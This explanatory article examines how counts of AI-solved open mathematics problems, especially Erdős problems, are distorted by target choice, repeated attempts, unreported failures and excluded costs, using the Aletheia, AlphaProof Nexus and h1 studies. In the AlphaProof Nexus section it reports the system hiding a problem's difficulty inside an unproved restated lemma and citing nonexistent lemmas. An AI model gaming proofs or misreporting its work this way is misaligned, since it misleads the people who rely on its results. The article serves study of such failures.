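# Selection effects in counts of open problems solved by AI

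## What do counts of AI-solved open problems count?

Selection effects in counts of open problems solved by artificial intelligence (AI) are distortions that arise because the problems people hear about are not a fair sample of the problems AI systems have tried. Since late 2025, AI systems, most of them large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write text in reply), have solved many problems that mathematicians had not. The number of these solutions, which people often take as a measure of the systems' ability, depends on that ability but also on the choice of problems, the number of tries at each one, and the habit of announcing successes but not failures.

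### Erdős problems and the basic terms

The best-known source of such problems is Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions and often offered a cash prize for the first solution. The prizes ranged from $10 to thousands of dollars for problems he thought important or difficult, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the questions for his own use in early 2023 and put them on a website, erdosproblems.com. Each problem has a number and a status, such as open or solved. The collection has kept growing. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a catalogue dated October 11, 2026 that contains 1,221 Erdős problems.

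An open problem is a question with no known published solution. On Bloom's site, the label "open" in practice means only that somebody searched for a published solution and did not find one. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and a friend, Liam Price, had obtained from a language model. They believed it was the first time a language model had independently solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

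A resolution is a proof or disproof of the problem as intended, not a partial result or the discovery of an old solution in the literature. Problem 333 therefore does not count as a resolution, but Problem 728 does, because Barreto and Price had a solution from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro by January 4, 2026, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

Many of these solutions now come with a check in Lean, a language in which a person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in enough detail for a computer to verify every step. The online tracker *Erdős problems in the AI era* listed Lean solutions for 313 of the 576 resolved Erdős problems as of October 17, 2026. A Lean check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it matches the question Erdős asked or that the result is new. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI work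 in formal mathematics, returns to that distinction throughout.

An attempt is one run of an AI system on one problem under a stated budget of money, time or computing. Informal work with chatbots rarely divides into such runs. Price's method was to ask a chatbot for a solution, give the answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot for criticism, and repeat the process until something looked workable. That could count as one attempt or twenty, depending on where one attempt ends and the next begins. Benchmark designers settle this in advance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) stopped each standard run at $300 or 72 hours.

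A success rate is the number of resolutions divided by a denominator, which is either the number of problems tried or the number of attempts made. Suppose a system tries 100 problems ten times each and resolves five of them, each in only one of the ten attempts. Its success rate is 5% per problem and 0.5% per attempt. The statement "AI solved five open problems" is true of this system, but it would be equally true of a system that tried only five problems and solved them all.

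The simplest count is the number of resolved problems in the Erdős database, which rose by 224, to 576, between September 2025 and October 17, 2026. The monthly figures in *Erdős problems in the AI era* show that 177 problems went from unresolved to resolved. Another 54, nearly a quarter of the net rise, were already resolved when they entered the database, and seven reversals and removals brought the total down to 224. The number of unresolved problems also rose slightly, from 640 to 645, because new ones were added. None of these figures separates the work of AI from the work of humans.

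### Tao's wiki of AI contributions

Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public wiki that groups contributions to the Erdős problems by what the AI did, how much the humans did, and whether comparable work already existed. Jiang and colleagues, including Tao, counted the wiki's entries as of September 4, 2026.

| Category on the wiki | Problems | What it covers |
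|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | "Non-significant" human involvement; no comparable earlier work found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | "Non-significant" human involvement; comparable earlier work found afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | "Non-significant" human involvement; comparable earlier work known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | "Significant" human involvement |
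| Literature search | 77 | AI-assisted search for earlier or related work |
| Formalization | 184 | A known proof or result put into a formal language |
| Rewriting | 9 | Help with rewriting or exposition |
| Computation | 3 | Help with calculations |

The wiki's editors no longer update it, and a notice there dates its latest data to June 30, 2026. The table therefore omits later results, including solutions to three Erdős problems that OpenAI announced on August 1.

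The number of Erdős problems AI had solved by the end of June depends on which of the page's eight rows are counted. A strict count takes only the 57 in the top row. Counting every problem where humans did little adds the next two rows and gives 118. Including collaborations brings the sum to 234, and all eight rows add up to 507. A headline writer could defend most of these numbers, but 507 is clearly not a sensible count, because one problem can appear in several rows and the largest row consists of formalizations, which need not solve anything new.

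Even 57 is not a count of resolutions. Jiang and colleagues point out that the register behind the table mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones, and that an accepted formal proof may concern a weakened version of the problem, leaving the original question open. Entries can also change category when somebody finds an old paper, much as happened with Problem 333, so today's standalone count may shrink even if nobody made a mathematical error.

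The wiki also doesn't record the total number of attempts. A hobbyist who tried forty problems with a chatbot and solved one could appear there only for the success. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven tried to fill part of this gap with a separate database of AI attempts on the Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, one to two percent of the attempts they tracked succeeded, mostly on easier problems. Someone who saw only the successes could not have estimated that rate. Newer models may do better.

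### The count of papers in "The Gold Rush in AI4Math"

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) is a much broader tally that covers all of mathematics. It includes all 32,944 mathematics papers that appeared between March 1 and August 20, 2026 on arXiv, where mathematicians post papers before journals review them. In 3,575 of these papers, the authors disclosed some use of AI. The use was substantive in 1,712, meaning that AI helped to build a proof, formulate a problem, formalize or verify an argument, or do similar research work.

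The 1,712 papers yielded 717 records of named open problems. Of these, 510 (71%) concern fully resolved problems, with 329 labeled "resolved true" and 181 labeled "resolved false". Another 103 concern problems that remain open, 93 concern problems that are partly resolved, and 11 are unclear.

The 71% is a share of the problems that appeared in papers, so it is not a success rate. Mathematicians seldom post a paper to report that an AI made no progress on a conjecture, so most failures are missing from the 717. The 103 open records are not necessarily failures either, because authors can discuss or pose a problem without having tried to solve it with AI.

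The labels came from GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI language model, which filled in a questionnaire about each paper and quoted the text as evidence. It relied on the authors' own descriptions and did not check the mathematics, so it recorded a conjecture as resolved if the authors wrote that they had proved it. Jin and colleagues present the figures as evidence about the claims that appear in AI-assisted papers, and warn against treating them as a definitive count of problems that AI has solved. They had recruited more than ten volunteers to check a sample of the papers manually, but that check was still in progress when they wrote.

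Individual records show why the warning is needed. Jin and colleagues' list of the fifty oldest problems in the resolved group includes the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in the 1940s, and the Grothendieck vanishing theorem, a textbook result for decades. Presumably AI helped to formalize these theorems or find new proofs of them, which may be useful work but resolves no open problem.

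The same list has two entries for the sum-product conjecture, which concerns how few distinct sums and products a set of numbers can have at once, and marks both as disproved. One entry specifies the real numbers, for which humans and AI found a counterexample. But Quanta Magazine notes that the conjecture remains open for integers, the version that Adamczewski and Bloom included among their open Erdős problems. So two entries can record the same result, and "disproved" can refer to a different version of the problem from the one most readers have in mind.

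The total also counts old and new problems equally. Jin and colleagues could find the year of origin for 329 of the 717 records (coincidentally, also the number of "resolved true" records). Of these, 92 concern problems from before 2000, and 36 concern problems posed in 2026. A question that is a few months old may be hard, but few people have had time to try to solve it and fail, yet it adds as much to the total as a conjecture from the 1930s. The age split among the other 388 records is unknown.

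The method also misses results whose authors used AI without mentioning it, and results that never appeared on arXiv. The true number of problems that AI helped to solve in those months could therefore be higher or lower than 510, and the data do little to show which. The figure cannot be added to the wiki's because the two overlap. Of the fifty oldest resolved records, 14 have to do with Erdős.

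### Tao's list of shortcomings

Tao raised the general difficulty in a talk at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians (covered in Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). The written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), is mainly about what mathematicians should value if AI becomes good at research. The relevant part here is the few paragraphs on how good AI is, before Tao sets that question aside.

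He states the claim about AI ability as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some level of human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields with some rate of success. Different ways of filling in each "some" give very different conjectures. A count of solved problems shows that at least one version of the template is true, but it doesn't measure the expense, the supervision or the success rate.

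Tao adds that most of the public evidence did not come from controlled conditions, and that the people who produce it have non-scientific incentives. Adamczewski and Bloom group his complaints into four shortcomings and add a fifth.

Counts of solved problems are subject to reporting bias, the tendency to publish successes more often than failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", which fairly describes both tallies above. Announcements also often leave out the number of attempts and the amount of computing used, even though a solution that took one run and a few dollars shows a different ability from one that took a thousand runs.

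The third complaint concerns human help. The wiki handles this better than most sources because it at least labels human involvement as significant or not, but it is hard to decide which help is significant. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to word their prompts to make the problem look easier than it was. Quanta Magazine quotes Barreto calling this "gaslighting". The prompts supplied no mathematics, but the model might have solved nothing without them. Readers cannot tell from a finished proof how much of this steering took place.

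Another problem is overlap with earlier literature, which Tao calls contamination. Adamczewski and Bloom treat it as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Further along, it combines known techniques in a way nobody had tried, which can be perfectly good research. The wiki's three categories for work with little human involvement are an attempt to mark out this range. They are only as reliable as the literature searches behind them, and Problem 333 stayed listed as open on the site because nobody had searched the literature well enough.

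Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth shortcoming, which is that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. Of the five, this bears most directly on whether ability is rising. Suppose a new model solves a problem in May. If nobody gave that problem to the model from January, the success may reflect a new ability, or the January model may have been able to solve it too.

None of the five selection effects makes a correct proof less correct. A Lean-checked solution to a problem that really was open shows that the system can solve such a problem at least once, however many failures came before it. The selection effects become a problem when people add up such solutions and treat the total as a score.

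### Many attempts, target selection and reporting bias

Three separate mechanisms can push a total of this kind away from ability, and people often run them together under the name of cherry-picking.

Making more attempts at each problem raises the count of resolved problems, even if the system's ability stays the same. If a system has a chance q of resolving a problem in one attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of resolving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For example, a system with a 1% chance per attempt at each of 1,000 open problems will resolve about 10 of them with one attempt per problem, and about 96 with ten. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

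Target selection, the choice of which problems to try, works differently. Suppose the same list of 1,000 contains 50 problems on which a system has a 20% chance, and it has no chance on the rest. Someone who can identify those 50 and tries them will get about 10 solutions, while someone who tries 50 at random will most likely get none or one. This difference can arise without any dishonesty. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao said that current models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit". He meant it partly as praise, because the work is tedious and humans do not want to do it. But a total made up mostly of easy problems shows little about how AI does on harder ones. Epoch AI reports Bloom's estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of the calibre he later chose for FrontierMath Erdős, whereas the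 wiki's standalone row alone has 57.

Reporting bias doesn't change the total number of problems solved. A company that solves ten problems and hides ninety failures has still solved ten. But leaving out failures undercounts attempts, which distorts any success rate or trend calculated from them. Many of the missing failures also come from outside companies. Bloom was surprised to find that, until May 2026, most of the new results on his site came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models. Their failed attempts are scattered across thousands of private chat histories, so corporate disclosure rules would not recover them.

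Companies could at least publish their own records, including failures. OpenAI has said that it posed about 4,000 problems for its October 2026 collection of results. Jiang and colleagues cite that figure when they caution against inferring a success rate from the size of the collection. An outsider who sees ten solutions but not the failures cannot tell whether the solutions came from an able system, many attempts or a well-chosen list of easy problems.

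## How can the count rise when the model is no better?

One formula combines the effects of ability, target selection, repeated attempts and publication. The expected count of published resolutions is the sum, over every problem on a list, of

a × r × [1 − (1 − p)^k]

Here a is 1 if somebody tries the problem with AI and 0 if nobody does, p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and k is the number of attempts. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one succeeds. The chance that a success becomes public is r. The expected count is an average over many imagined repetitions, so it can be a fraction.

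The count can rise while the model stays the same, because only p depends on how good the system is and people decide the rest. When a company runs its system on problems it hadn't tried before, some of the a's change from 0 to 1. Cheaper computing raises k. A public register such as Tao's wiki probably raises r, because it gives hobbyists somewhere to post their proofs.

The formula assumes that attempts on a problem are independent, so one failure does not change the next attempt's chance of success. This is close to true when each attempt is a fresh run of the same system with the same prompt, since nothing carries over between runs. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the attempts can still be independent, with a p close to zero on that problem.

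Attempts are not independent when people build on earlier ones. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated proving service on 2,012 benchmark entries, which were not open problems. The first attempt proved 83.4% of them, and restarting the failures from their saved work brought the total to 94.2%. Among the 24 entries from recent mathematical competitions, the number proved rose from 5 to 22. The team used two versions of the model and ran a different model on one competition problem, but most of the rise presumably came from continuing earlier attempts.

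### An invented list of 700 problems

Suppose a list contains 700 open problems. A hundred are neglected, meaning few people have ever worked on them, and an AI system has a 2% chance of solving each in one attempt. Another 500 are ordinary, with a 0.1% chance, and the last 100 are hard, with a 0.001% chance. People try every problem and publish every success, so a and r are always 1. The table gives the expected number of resolutions.

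| Group | Problems | p | 1 attempt each | 10 attempts each | 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected | 100 | 2% | 2.0 | 18.3 | 86.7 |
| Ordinary | 500 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 5.0 | 47.6 |
| Hard | 100 | 0.001% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Total | 700 | | 2.5 | 23.3 | 134.4 |

The model is the same in every column. Someone who saw the totals in three successive months, without knowing how many attempts were made, could easily report a huge increase in ability. To get 23 resolutions with one attempt per problem, the model's chances of success would have to be about nine times as high.

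Almost none of the extra resolutions are of hard problems. Even after 100 attempts at each hard problem, or 10,000 in total, there is only about a one-in-ten chance that any has been solved. The ordinary problems contribute half a resolution in the first column and nearly 48 in the last, an increase that could be mistaken for the model progressing from neglected problems to tougher ones.

The two success rates move in opposite directions, so someone could truthfully report either a rise or a fall. Between the first column and the last, the rate per problem rises from 0.36% to 19%, while the rate per attempt falls from 0.36% to 0.19%, because many of the later attempts are on problems that the system has already solved or has almost no chance of solving.

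Choosing targets well can raise the count as much as making more attempts. One attempt at each of the 700 problems gives an expected 2.5 resolutions. If somebody can identify the neglected group and makes all 700 attempts there, seven per problem, the expected number is about 13. In practice, the neglected problems would start to run out, so the count could later rise more slowly without the model getting any worse.

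### pass@k and the spread of difficulty

AI researchers call the quantity in the square bracket pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts on a problem succeeds. For a list of problems, they average this chance over the list, as in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026). If people try every problem k times and publish every success, the expected count is the number of problems times this average.

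Using the average p in the formula overestimates the number of resolutions when the chances differ between problems. The average chance per attempt across the invented list is 0.36%. If every problem had exactly that chance, 100 attempts at each would produce about 211 resolutions. The invented list produces only 134 because its chances are so uneven, and repeated attempts do little for a problem that is already solved or nearly hopeless.

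The same difficulty can arise inside each group. A 2% average for the neglected problems could mean that each has a 2% chance, as the table assumes, or that the system always solves two of them and never solves the other 98. One attempt per problem gives two resolutions either way, but 100 attempts per problem give about 87 in the first case and still two in the second. So the 134 in the table is the most that these group averages allow if attempts are independent.

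Theoretical work on repeated attempts is largely about this spread. The chance that every attempt at a single problem fails shrinks exponentially as k grows, but the share of a list still unsolved can shrink much more slowly, roughly as k^(−α) for some positive α. According to the theorems in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), this slow improvement depends on how many problems have a p close to zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that each halving of the unsolved share multiplies the number of attempts needed by 2^(1/α), which is four if α is 0.5. Problems with a p of exactly zero stay unsolved regardless of the number of attempts.

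A curve of total successes isn't enough to determine why it bends. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), a mixture of easy and difficult problems leads to the same sort of curve as a correlation between attempts. Repeated runs on each problem help to separate these explanations, but *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n runs per problem do not determine pass@k for any k above n without further assumptions, however many problems the test includes. For example, a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail sixteen times in a row 44% of the time, so sixteen failures don't distinguish that chance from zero.

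Extra attempts can partly substitute for ability. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, compared the share of problems models solved as the number of attempts grew. The curves for models from the same family were similar once shifted to line up, so a weaker model with enough extra attempts could solve about the same share of problems as a stronger one with few.

More attempts do not always produce more solutions to open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, reports that two smaller Gemini models solved none of nine Erdős problems in 100 attempts each, although a larger Gemini model had solved all nine in the same program. So a system needs some ability before repetition can help, and a solution found after many attempts is still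 evidence of that ability.

### Unpublished failures

The more failures go unpublished, the more the public record overstates the success rate. Suppose people make 500 attempts, each on a different problem, and ten succeed. The true success rate is 2%. All ten successes become public, but only 5% of the 490 failures do, or 24.5 on average. The public record then contains ten successes in about 34.5 attempts, an apparent success rate of 29%.

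The true rate in this example is plausible, since Ivanisvili and Seven's database of attempts on Erdős problems put it at one to two percent. The 5% is a guess, and the visible rate depends heavily on it. If 10% of the failures became public, the visible rate would be 17%. If only 1% did, it would be 67%. In general, if s is the true rate, f is the share of failures that become public, and all successes become public, the visible rate is s / [s + f × (1 − s)].

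The visible success rate can therefore rise even when the model is no better. If f, the share of failures that people mention, drops from 10% to 5%, the visible rate rises from 17% to 29% with the same model and the same ten successes. People could mention fewer failures simply because failed attempts are no longer news. Nobody knows f for the Erdős problems or how it has changed, so nobody can calculate the true rate from the visible one.

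The published count depends on r, the share of successes that become public. If r rises from one half to 1, the count doubles, again with no change in the model. This seems to matter less for famous problems, because anyone who solves one has a strong reason to announce it, than for obscure ones, where a solver may not think the result worth writing up.

### Sixteen attempts at six Erdős problems

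Few studies attempt research problems enough times to put measured values into the formula. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) did so in *h1* for six Erdős problems, counting two parts of Problem 12 separately. The team, mostly at Meta, wanted to know whether a simple program around a language model could match more elaborate theorem-proving systems.

Their program, also called h1, is a harness, which is software that gives a model tools and keeps it working. The model edits a Lean file, gets back any errors, and tries again. When it submits a proof, a separate checker compares it with the original statement. If the checker rejects the proof, a second language-model call condenses the session into notes, and the model continues from the notes and the current file. An attempt ends when the checker accepts a proof, the money runs out, or Lean fails and the harness cannot recover.

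Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 16 times on each of the six problems. Of the 96 attempts, 66 succeeded. To estimate pass@3 for a problem, they took every group of three attempts from the 16 and calculated the share of groups with at least one success. If eight of the 16 attempts solve a problem, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@3 is 90%. The table gives the averages over all six problems, next to figures for the basic version of AlphaProof Nexus, which used the same model.

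| System | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@6 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 69% | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| AlphaProof Nexus (basic) | 36% | 63% | 76% | 82% |

The basic version's rate more than doubles between one attempt and ten. With the same model in the same program, the expected number of problems solved rises from about two of the six with one attempt each to about five with ten. So the effect in the invented example also occurs in practice, at least on these problems.

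The measured success rates also reflect differences in difficulty between the problems. If all six problems had shared the basic version's average chance of 36%, the formula would predict 73% after three attempts and 99% after ten. The measured figures are 63% and 82%. None of h1's 16 attempts solved Problem 125, so its curve flattens at five problems out of six (83%). All 16 attempts ended when Lean timed out, so the failures may be due more to the harness than to the model's mathematical ability. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus, which combines the same model with other tools, solved Problem 125 in half of its attempts.

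### Attempts of different sizes

The number of attempts means little without a budget, because one attempt can involve almost any amount of work. Moalla and colleagues point out that one attempt by the system Goedel-Architect may include up to 16 revisions of its proof plan, while one by another system, AxProverBase, may include 50 rounds of work. Both systems' developers report the result as pass@1. The longest successful h1 attempt took 95 hours of active running time.

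In the Erdős experiments, the team capped each attempt at $150 when comparing prompts and at $300 when comparing models. Spending more on a single attempt raised p. On the five problems that h1 could solve, one attempt per problem reached a success rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138, including failed attempts. Doing at least as well with three shorter attempts cost $202. At larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than any single attempt.

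Many short attempts can be a better use of money than one long attempt. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compares methods by −ln(1 − p) / c, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and c is its cost. If people can repeat the attempts freely, the method with the higher value gives the better chance of success for a given budget. For example, if a $1 attempt has a 2% chance of success and a $20 attempt has a 20% chance, twenty independent $1 attempts have a 33% chance for the same $20. Which method is better depends on the problem and the system, so a fair comparison between two dates needs both the number of attempts and the amount spent on each.

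Prompts can also affect the count. With the same model and the same $150 cap, a single attempt with detailed instructions did better on the six problems than six attempts with one-line instructions. The detailed prompt explained the tools and the rules for a valid proof, and told the model not to give up because a problem was open. It is reasonable to call a model with a better prompt or harness a better system, but a rise in the count that comes from such changes is not evidence that the model itself has improved.

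### Costs that leave out the failures

The main comparison in the h1 paper averages the cost of successful searches only. Moalla and colleagues did this to match the published figures for AlphaProof Nexus, whose developers had not released the cost of their failed searches. A group of attempts with no accepted proof therefore lowers the success rate but isn't counted in the average cost.

Leaving out the cost of failed attempts can make discovery look much cheaper than it is. Suppose each attempt costs $10 and 2% succeed. The average spending per success is then $500, not $10. For h1 on the five solvable problems, the gap is small ($121 for successful searches and $138 with failures included) because most attempts succeeded. It should be much larger on open problems in general, where most attempts fail.

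The cost can be substantial even on competition problems. With Claude Opus 4.7, h1 solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, at $105.82 per problem for four attempts, including failures. Another row in the same table lists 12 out of 12 at $29.01 per problem, from the best of six attempts, with a note that the cost excludes failures.

Ganguly and colleagues compared the cost of the successful run on an entry with the total cost of solving it, including earlier failed runs, across several benchmarks. The average total was 1.1 times the cost of the successful run on the benchmark with the smallest gap and 5.3 times on the recent competition problems. These ratios exclude entries that the system never solved, which accounted for 27% of all spending. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that their per-problem costs for AlphaProof Nexus do not cover the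 full cost of discovery, because finding the tractable problems was also expensive.

The convention also removed Problem 125 from the comparison. Because h1 never solved that problem, it has no average cost of successful searches there, so the main figure covers only the other five. On those five, h1's success rate for a single attempt is 82.5%, against 76% for the full AlphaProof Nexus. On all six, h1's rate falls to 69%, below AlphaProof Nexus's 72%. Moalla and colleagues disclose the omission and give the results for all six in an appendix, but a reader who looked only at the main figure would wrongly conclude that h1 did better on the full set.

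### Problems chosen because AI had already solved them

The six problems were not a fair sample of open problems either. Moalla and colleagues took them from a figure in the AlphaProof Nexus paper that compared several versions of that system on problems the full version had already solved. The full version would fail to solve most open Erdős problems. Strictly speaking, the six were no longer open, because their proofs were public by then, although h1 ran without internet access and used the same model that had helped find those proofs.

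The invented list shows how much this kind of choice can matter. After ten attempts at each of the 700 problems, the system has solved about 23, roughly four-fifths of them from the neglected group. Even if neither team hides anything, a second team that tests the same system on only those 23 will measure a success rate of about 1.6% per attempt, more than four times the average for the whole list.

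The choice was defensible because the h1 team wanted to compare harnesses on the same problems, and problems that a rival system had already solved should, if anything, favor the rival. But it would be a mistake to read 69% as the chance that h1 solves an open Erdős problem.

A separate experiment in the same paper gives a very different number. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model from OpenAI, h1 tried 236 targets listed as open in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of conjectures written in Lean. It settled eight, or 3.4%. The two experiments used different models and kinds of problem, so selection may not explain the whole gap. The paper does not give the number of attempts per target, which makes the 3.4% hard to compare with other rates.

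Two of those eight concern variants of Erdős problems, not the main questions, and the team had to correct the Lean statements of two others before h1 proved them. h1 also quickly "disproved" several other conjectures because their Lean statements were wrong. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture for four-dimensional spaces, whose Lean statement lacked a necessary condition. Moalla and colleagues did not count these disproofs, but a less careful team could have, and more attempts would have produced more of them.

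## What happened when models were run over whole lists of problems?

A sweep runs one system on every problem in a list. The length of the list is the denominator for a success rate, which most announcements don't provide. Google DeepMind has published two sweeps of Erdős problems, one from December 2025 and one from February 2026. Ivanisvili and Seven's database of attempts, new in January 2026, has no fixed list but includes failures. The success rate is a few percent or less in all three sources, although they define success differently.

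### Aletheia and the 700 open problems

Aletheia is a research agent that Google DeepMind built on Gemini Deep Think, a mode of Gemini that reasons for longer before answering. It writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, checks it with a built-in verifier, and revises it. From December 2 to 9, 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran it on all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's site, and they report the results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026).

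| Stage | Problems left | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Marked open on Bloom's site | 700 | |
| Aletheia's own verifier | 212 | 488 |
| First check by mathematicians | 27 | 185 |
| Review by specialists | 13 | 14 |

The team ran the verifier first because they did not have enough experts to read 700 answers. Nobody graded the 488 answers it filtered out, so the sweep may have missed some correct proofs. Most of the mathematicians who made the next check were working outside their own fields. They aimed for speed, which may have made their judgments noisier. Specialists then examined the remaining 27 answers and asked outside experts for help when a proof was correct but might not be new.

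In the final grading, only 13 of the 212 answers correctly resolved the question Erdős had meant to ask. The graders found 137 fundamentally flawed and could not give a clear verdict on 12, for example because the question itself was open-ended. The other 50 were correct proofs of something Erdős had not meant to ask, and the unintended version was often trivial.

Most of the misreadings came from ambiguous definitions. The team had not given Aletheia the conventions listed on Bloom's site, so it often chose a different standard meaning for a technical term. Sometimes the problem itself was badly worded. Aletheia correctly solved the non-trivial question listed as Problem 75, but outside experts pointed out that Erdős's wording, which the site had copied accurately from one of his papers, was flawed. A Lean check would have caught the 137 flawed proofs but not these 50 misreadings.

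### What the 13 problems were

For five of the 13, Aletheia found that somebody had already published a solution. One was Problem 333, which Barreto and Price briefly believed they had solved later that December.

Aletheia solved another four problems correctly, but the human checkers then found an older solution to each. Problem 397, for instance, was a variant of a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not copied these solutions. They could not rule out that the model had absorbed them in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

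Two more were partial solutions. Aletheia answered the first of two questions in Problem 1040 correctly but got the second wrong. It disproved Problem 654 as Bloom's site states it, but gave an incorrect answer to a version elsewhere in Erdős's papers that has an extra condition.

This leaves two full resolutions, Problems 652 and 1051, both with qualifications. The solution to 652 follows immediately from a published theorem. Aletheia attributed the theorem to a paper the team could not find and got the exponents wrong, so humans had to correct it.

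Five mathematicians graded the original answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought one important step was too loosely justified, and they never agreed. The paper therefore prints an answer from a different run, which the team had done for a separate experiment on problems where Aletheia had already succeeded. A strict grader could credit the original sweep with only one full resolution.

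### How the number of new solutions fell

The first version of the paper, from January 2026, counted five problems with seemingly new solutions and eight with earlier ones. In the February 5 revision, the counts are four and nine, because Problem 935 moved to the second group. Aletheia had answered one of that problem's three questions with an argument that experts already knew well.

Before publication, the team had counted as many as nine new solutions. Feng and colleagues attribute every decrease to finding earlier literature, not to mathematical errors. They also describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty, so the number could fall again, though it apparently hasn't yet. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a survey from November, also reports that Aletheia solved four of the 700 problems, although that figure includes the two partial solutions.

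### Why 13 out of 700 is not a proof success rate

Aletheia helped to clarify the status or content of 13 of the 700 listed problems, or 1.9%. This isn't the chance that Aletheia proves an open problem, because nine of the 13 were not really open, and for five of those nine Aletheia did not need to find a proof. The table gives alternative figures.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of all 700 | Share of the 200 clearly graded |
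|---|---|---|---|
| Any technically correct answer | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| New solution, full or partial | 4 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| New full resolution | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The best estimate of the success rate per problem is 0.3%, or 0.6% if partial solutions count. Removing the nine problems that were not really open from the denominator barely changes either figure. The percentages in the last column instead show how far a mathematician should trust an answer that has passed the verifier. About two-thirds of those answers were wrong, and one in 15 correctly addressed the intended question.

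AI could solve more of the problems at the time than the sweep found. By February 5, Feng and colleagues had listed six more Erdős problems for which other people had found new solutions using AI: 205, 281, 401, 543, 728 and 729. At least five of these solutions came from GPT-5.2 Pro. All six problems were presumably on the list of 700, because Bloom's site still listed them as open in December. So one failed attempt by one system is weak evidence that a problem is too hard for AI. Repeating the whole sweep with a newer model would be the most direct comparison, but no one seems to have published one.

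### AlphaProof Nexus and 353 formal statements

AlphaProof Nexus writes its proofs in Lean, so flawed proofs never reach a human grader. The full version runs ten copies of a Gemini 3.1 Pro agent on the same problem. Each copy edits a partial proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. It can also call AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind theorem prover, to fill in smaller steps. The partial proofs go into a shared pool, where a cheaper Gemini model ranks them by how promising they look. The copies mostly continue from the highest-ranked ones. The search stops when it finds a complete proof or after 3,000 working sessions.

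In early February 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran this system on all 353 Erdős statements then in the Formal Conjectures collection. The system resolved nine, or 2.5%. The team did not choose the targets, which removes one source of selection. But volunteers had chosen which problems to put into Lean, and the team acknowledges that this favors problems that are easy to formalize.

The team also examined a random sample of the failures. In many of the best partial proofs, the system had moved the whole difficulty of the problem into a single unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, despite instructions in the prompt not to do this. In others, it relied on lemmas that it described as established results but that the team found did not exist. A system that wrote its proofs in prose might have submitted some of these as solutions.

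Each solved problem cost a few hundred dollars, excluding about $60 per problem for AlphaProof's own computing and everything spent on the 344 statements the system did not resolve. If the 353 searches cost $300 each on average, the sweep would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each resolved statement. The real figure could be higher, since a failed search runs until it reaches the limit.

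A repeat of the sweep would probably not solve the same nine problems. The full version's 50% success rate on Problem 125 suggests that the 344 failures may include others with similar odds. The basic version also solved all nine when it had 100 attempts at each, but the team tested it only on those nine. On all 353, it might have solved fewer problems or different ones.

### Nine statements, seven problems

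The nine statements belong to seven numbered problems, because Problems 12 and 741 each account for two. The 353 statements must therefore cover fewer than 353 problems, so the 2.5% rate is per statement, not per problem. Most of the seven also need some qualification.

| Problem | Statements resolved | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | A third part remains open |
| 26 | 1 | A variant that Erdős did not pose; his own question already had an answer |
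| 125 | 1 | The team changed "density" to "lower density" after a first proof |
| 138 | 1 | A variant, not the main question |
| 152 | 1 | None |
| 741 | 2 | The team changed "density" to "upper density" in one part after a first proof |
| 846 | 1 | The result also follows from an argument in an earlier paper |

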